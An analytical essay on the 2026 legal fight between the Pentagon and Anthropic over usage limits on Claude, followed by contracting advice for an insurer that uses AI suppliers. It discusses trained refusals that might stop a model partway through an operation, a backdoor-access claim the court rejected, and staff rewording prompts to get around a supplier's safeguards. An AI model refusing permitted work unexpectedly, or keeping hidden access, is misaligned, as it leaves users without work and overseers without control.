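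On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum directing the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. It called for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, *Judge*, 2026). Hegseth signed a formal determination on March 3, and on March 6 the department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. The government also banned defense contractors from any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military", according to the *Order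 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. It challenged his use of an older defense procurement law in a case before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear the challenge to his use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

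Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had punished it for making the dispute public, which would violate the First Amendment. The administration appealed, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed one company's "relatively contained" financial risk against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war.

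On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim and made the block permanent. She found that the government had retaliated unlawfully and had failed to give the company notice and a chance to respond. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to Claude inside military systems, but MeriTalk reports that Lin found no such access. She also pointed out that days before Hegseth designated Anthropic a threat, he had proposed compelling the company to supply Claude. Her ruling set aside orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but she ruled for the government on several agencies that had issued no final order. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, the government was expected to appeal.

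The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. The disagreement was largely about the definition of a supply-chain risk in the 2018 law, which lists acts such as sabotaging a system, "maliciously introduc[ing] unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" it. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as meaning only to arrange, operate or control skillfully, so a company's actions could make it a risk even without a bad motive. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

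Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered subversive acts by deceptive means. She warned that on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, shares this worry. It has an obvious interest in the issue, but the worry seems well founded. Anthropic had stated its two limits openly, and a law that treats an open contract term like hidden sabotage gives other suppliers a reason to drop their limits or avoid government work.

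On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case against the Department of War. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that the case was still open in November.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its information systems, including those that contractors run for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and the government can't bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Contractors may still find it simpler to drop Anthropic's products entirely. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggest that they assess whether to do so.

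Neither court required the department to buy from Anthropic. Lin called the department "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor, and by June it had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors. The courts also didn't decide whether autonomous weapons are safe enough to use, or who should set the limits on an AI system the government buys. The rulings don't directly apply to private customers, who can't designate anyone a security risk.

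### The supplier's case and the customer's

Suppliers are well placed to know where their systems fail. Anthropic held that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers argued that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. The lawyers unintentionally supported Anthropic's claim to be heard, because a customer that can't evaluate a system this way has good reason to listen to its maker's warning. A supplier also sees misuse across all its customers. Anthropic consolidated its rules on deceptive campaigns after it found propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run networks of fake accounts, a pattern that no single employer could have noticed.

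Courts or other customers may also hold a supplier responsible for harm its system causes. Companies can ordinarily refuse work they think is wrong, and it is hard to see why software suppliers should be an exception.

However, technical knowledge supports only one of Anthropic's two exclusions. The company opposes mass surveillance because it considers it a violation of fundamental rights, and that objection would remain even if Claude did the job perfectly. Anthropic's engineers have no more authority than anyone else on whether mass surveillance violates those rights.

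The government's case is strongest on accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can forbid a kind of surveillance, but neither the public nor the soldiers who depend on the system chose Amodei. If two or three suppliers adopt the same restriction, it can work much like a law that no legislature passed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a vendor taking on critical military work while keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders are then unsure what the system will do.

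That uncertainty distinguishes AI from most other purchases. If a truck maker thinks the army has broken its contract, the truck keeps running and the two can argue about it later. A model trained to refuse certain requests may refuse in the middle of an operation. The D.C. Circuit's majority worried about "overly constrained" models shutting down unexpectedly. Anthropic's lack of remote access doesn't fully resolve this concern, because the refusals are trained into the model itself.

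The argument justifies testing a model thoroughly and choosing another supplier if the restrictions are unacceptable, but not cutting Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business. "Lawful" is also a weak standard where lawmakers haven't yet considered what AI makes possible, such as combining millions of separately harmless records into profiles of individuals. Until they do, it seems right that a supplier can openly refuse and a government can buy from another.

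This may not have freed the Pentagon from suppliers' limits. OpenAI's current usage policy requires all customers to preserve human judgment over high-stakes decisions, "including the use of force", and refers to prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance. How much these terms restrict the Pentagon in practice depends on the wording of its contract.

An insurer knows its clients and the law that governs its business better than any AI company does, though it has no mandate from voters. Most of its disagreements with a supplier will be about how much review a use needs, and the insurer can usually accept the supplier's position at moderate cost.

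### Reading the terms against the work

The insurer should begin with its list of approved uses and check each against the supplier's policy. The results can be surprising:

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a claim file for the handler | Exempt as internal work | No review condition unless the summary triggers an automated step | Apply the staff policy on data and checking |
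| Pay a claim in full automatically | No human review needed | No stated exemption for favorable decisions | Ask the supplier in writing before automating |
| Refuse or reduce a claim | Qualified reviewer, and the client must know about the AI | Human review | Meet Anthropic's conditions with either supplier |
| Judge staff's mood from recorded calls | Banned | Banned | Remove the feature |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. An insurer that automates full payments with Claude and later switches to an OpenAI model could break its new supplier's rules without changing its own procedures.

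The terms may also apply to systems that the insurer doesn't think of as Claude, such as recruitment software, even if the insurer has never dealt with Anthropic. Anthropic's policy covers customers who buy through cloud providers and people who use other companies' products that contain Claude. The insurer needs to ask each software vendor which models its product uses and who is responsible for telling applicants.

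Staff don't need to read any of this, because the firm can put the results in its own table of permitted uses. The table should also include an instruction to report a blocked legitimate request instead of rewording it until it works, since both suppliers treat getting around their safeguards as a violation. A fraud investigator who examines forged documents will probably run into a block sooner than most employees.

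### Changes, suspension and a second supplier

Anthropic offers to email customers when its commercial terms or usage policy change. That email should go to someone at the insurer with the authority to act on it, rather than to whoever opened the account. When OpenAI revised its rules in 2025, Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* listed next steps for deployers and noted that the new limits on licensed advice resembled Anthropic's. A customer who is unhappy with one supplier's rules may therefore gain less freedom than expected by switching to another.

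A month may be too short to redesign a claims process. The insurer could ask for 90 days' notice of any change that affects a use named in the contract, or for the right to keep the old terms until renewal. It could also ask the supplier to suspend only the offending account where possible, to give a reason, and to have a person decide an appeal within two working days. A supplier will want the power to act at once against a serious danger, and should have it, but one clerk's attempted fraud shouldn't stop 299 colleagues from working. The contract should let the insurer export its prompts, settings and logs after a suspension, since it will need them to continue the work elsewhere and contest the decision.

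A small firm may get none of this, but it can still prepare for losing access. The preparation should depend on the task. Employees can write letters without a chatbot for a week, but without the invoice agent the accounts department can't check every invoice by hand. For that job the insurer needs a second supplier under contract, with the same payment limits in place and a recent trial on old invoices. The trial matters because another model will make different mistakes.

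Replacing an AI system can take months, even for a customer with vast resources. The Defense Department had a 180-day deadline to remove Claude, and three months after the order it still had about a third of the transition left.

OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to train a model intended as a substitute for its own, so a company that builds a private replacement this way could breach its contract. For example, an insurer that trained its own fallback on a year of the chatbot's saved answers could lose access to the chatbot.

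### What would settle it

Appeals could settle what the government may do to a supplier it disagrees with. The full D.C. Circuit could adopt Henderson's reading of the 2018 law, and the Supreme Court could eventually take up either case. If the majority's reading stands, federal contractors will have to assume that enforcing an unwelcome usage limit can get them excluded. Whichever way the courts rule, officials and companies would still decide through negotiation whether AI may be used for weapons and surveillance.

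Only legislation can move that choice to elected representatives. Congress could specify which military decisions require a person and which kinds of AI surveillance are illegal. "Any lawful use" would then have limits that the public had some say in. Congress could also amend the 2018 law to state whether a supply-chain risk requires hostile intent. Suppliers could still refuse lawful work, but they would have less reason to write such rules themselves.

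Standard contract terms would help the insurer more than either. A group supported by the European Commission has already drafted model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. Insurers could agree through their trade association on similar clauses covering notice of policy changes, suspension and appeals, and then ask for them together. That would give a 300-person firm bargaining power it doesn't have alone.
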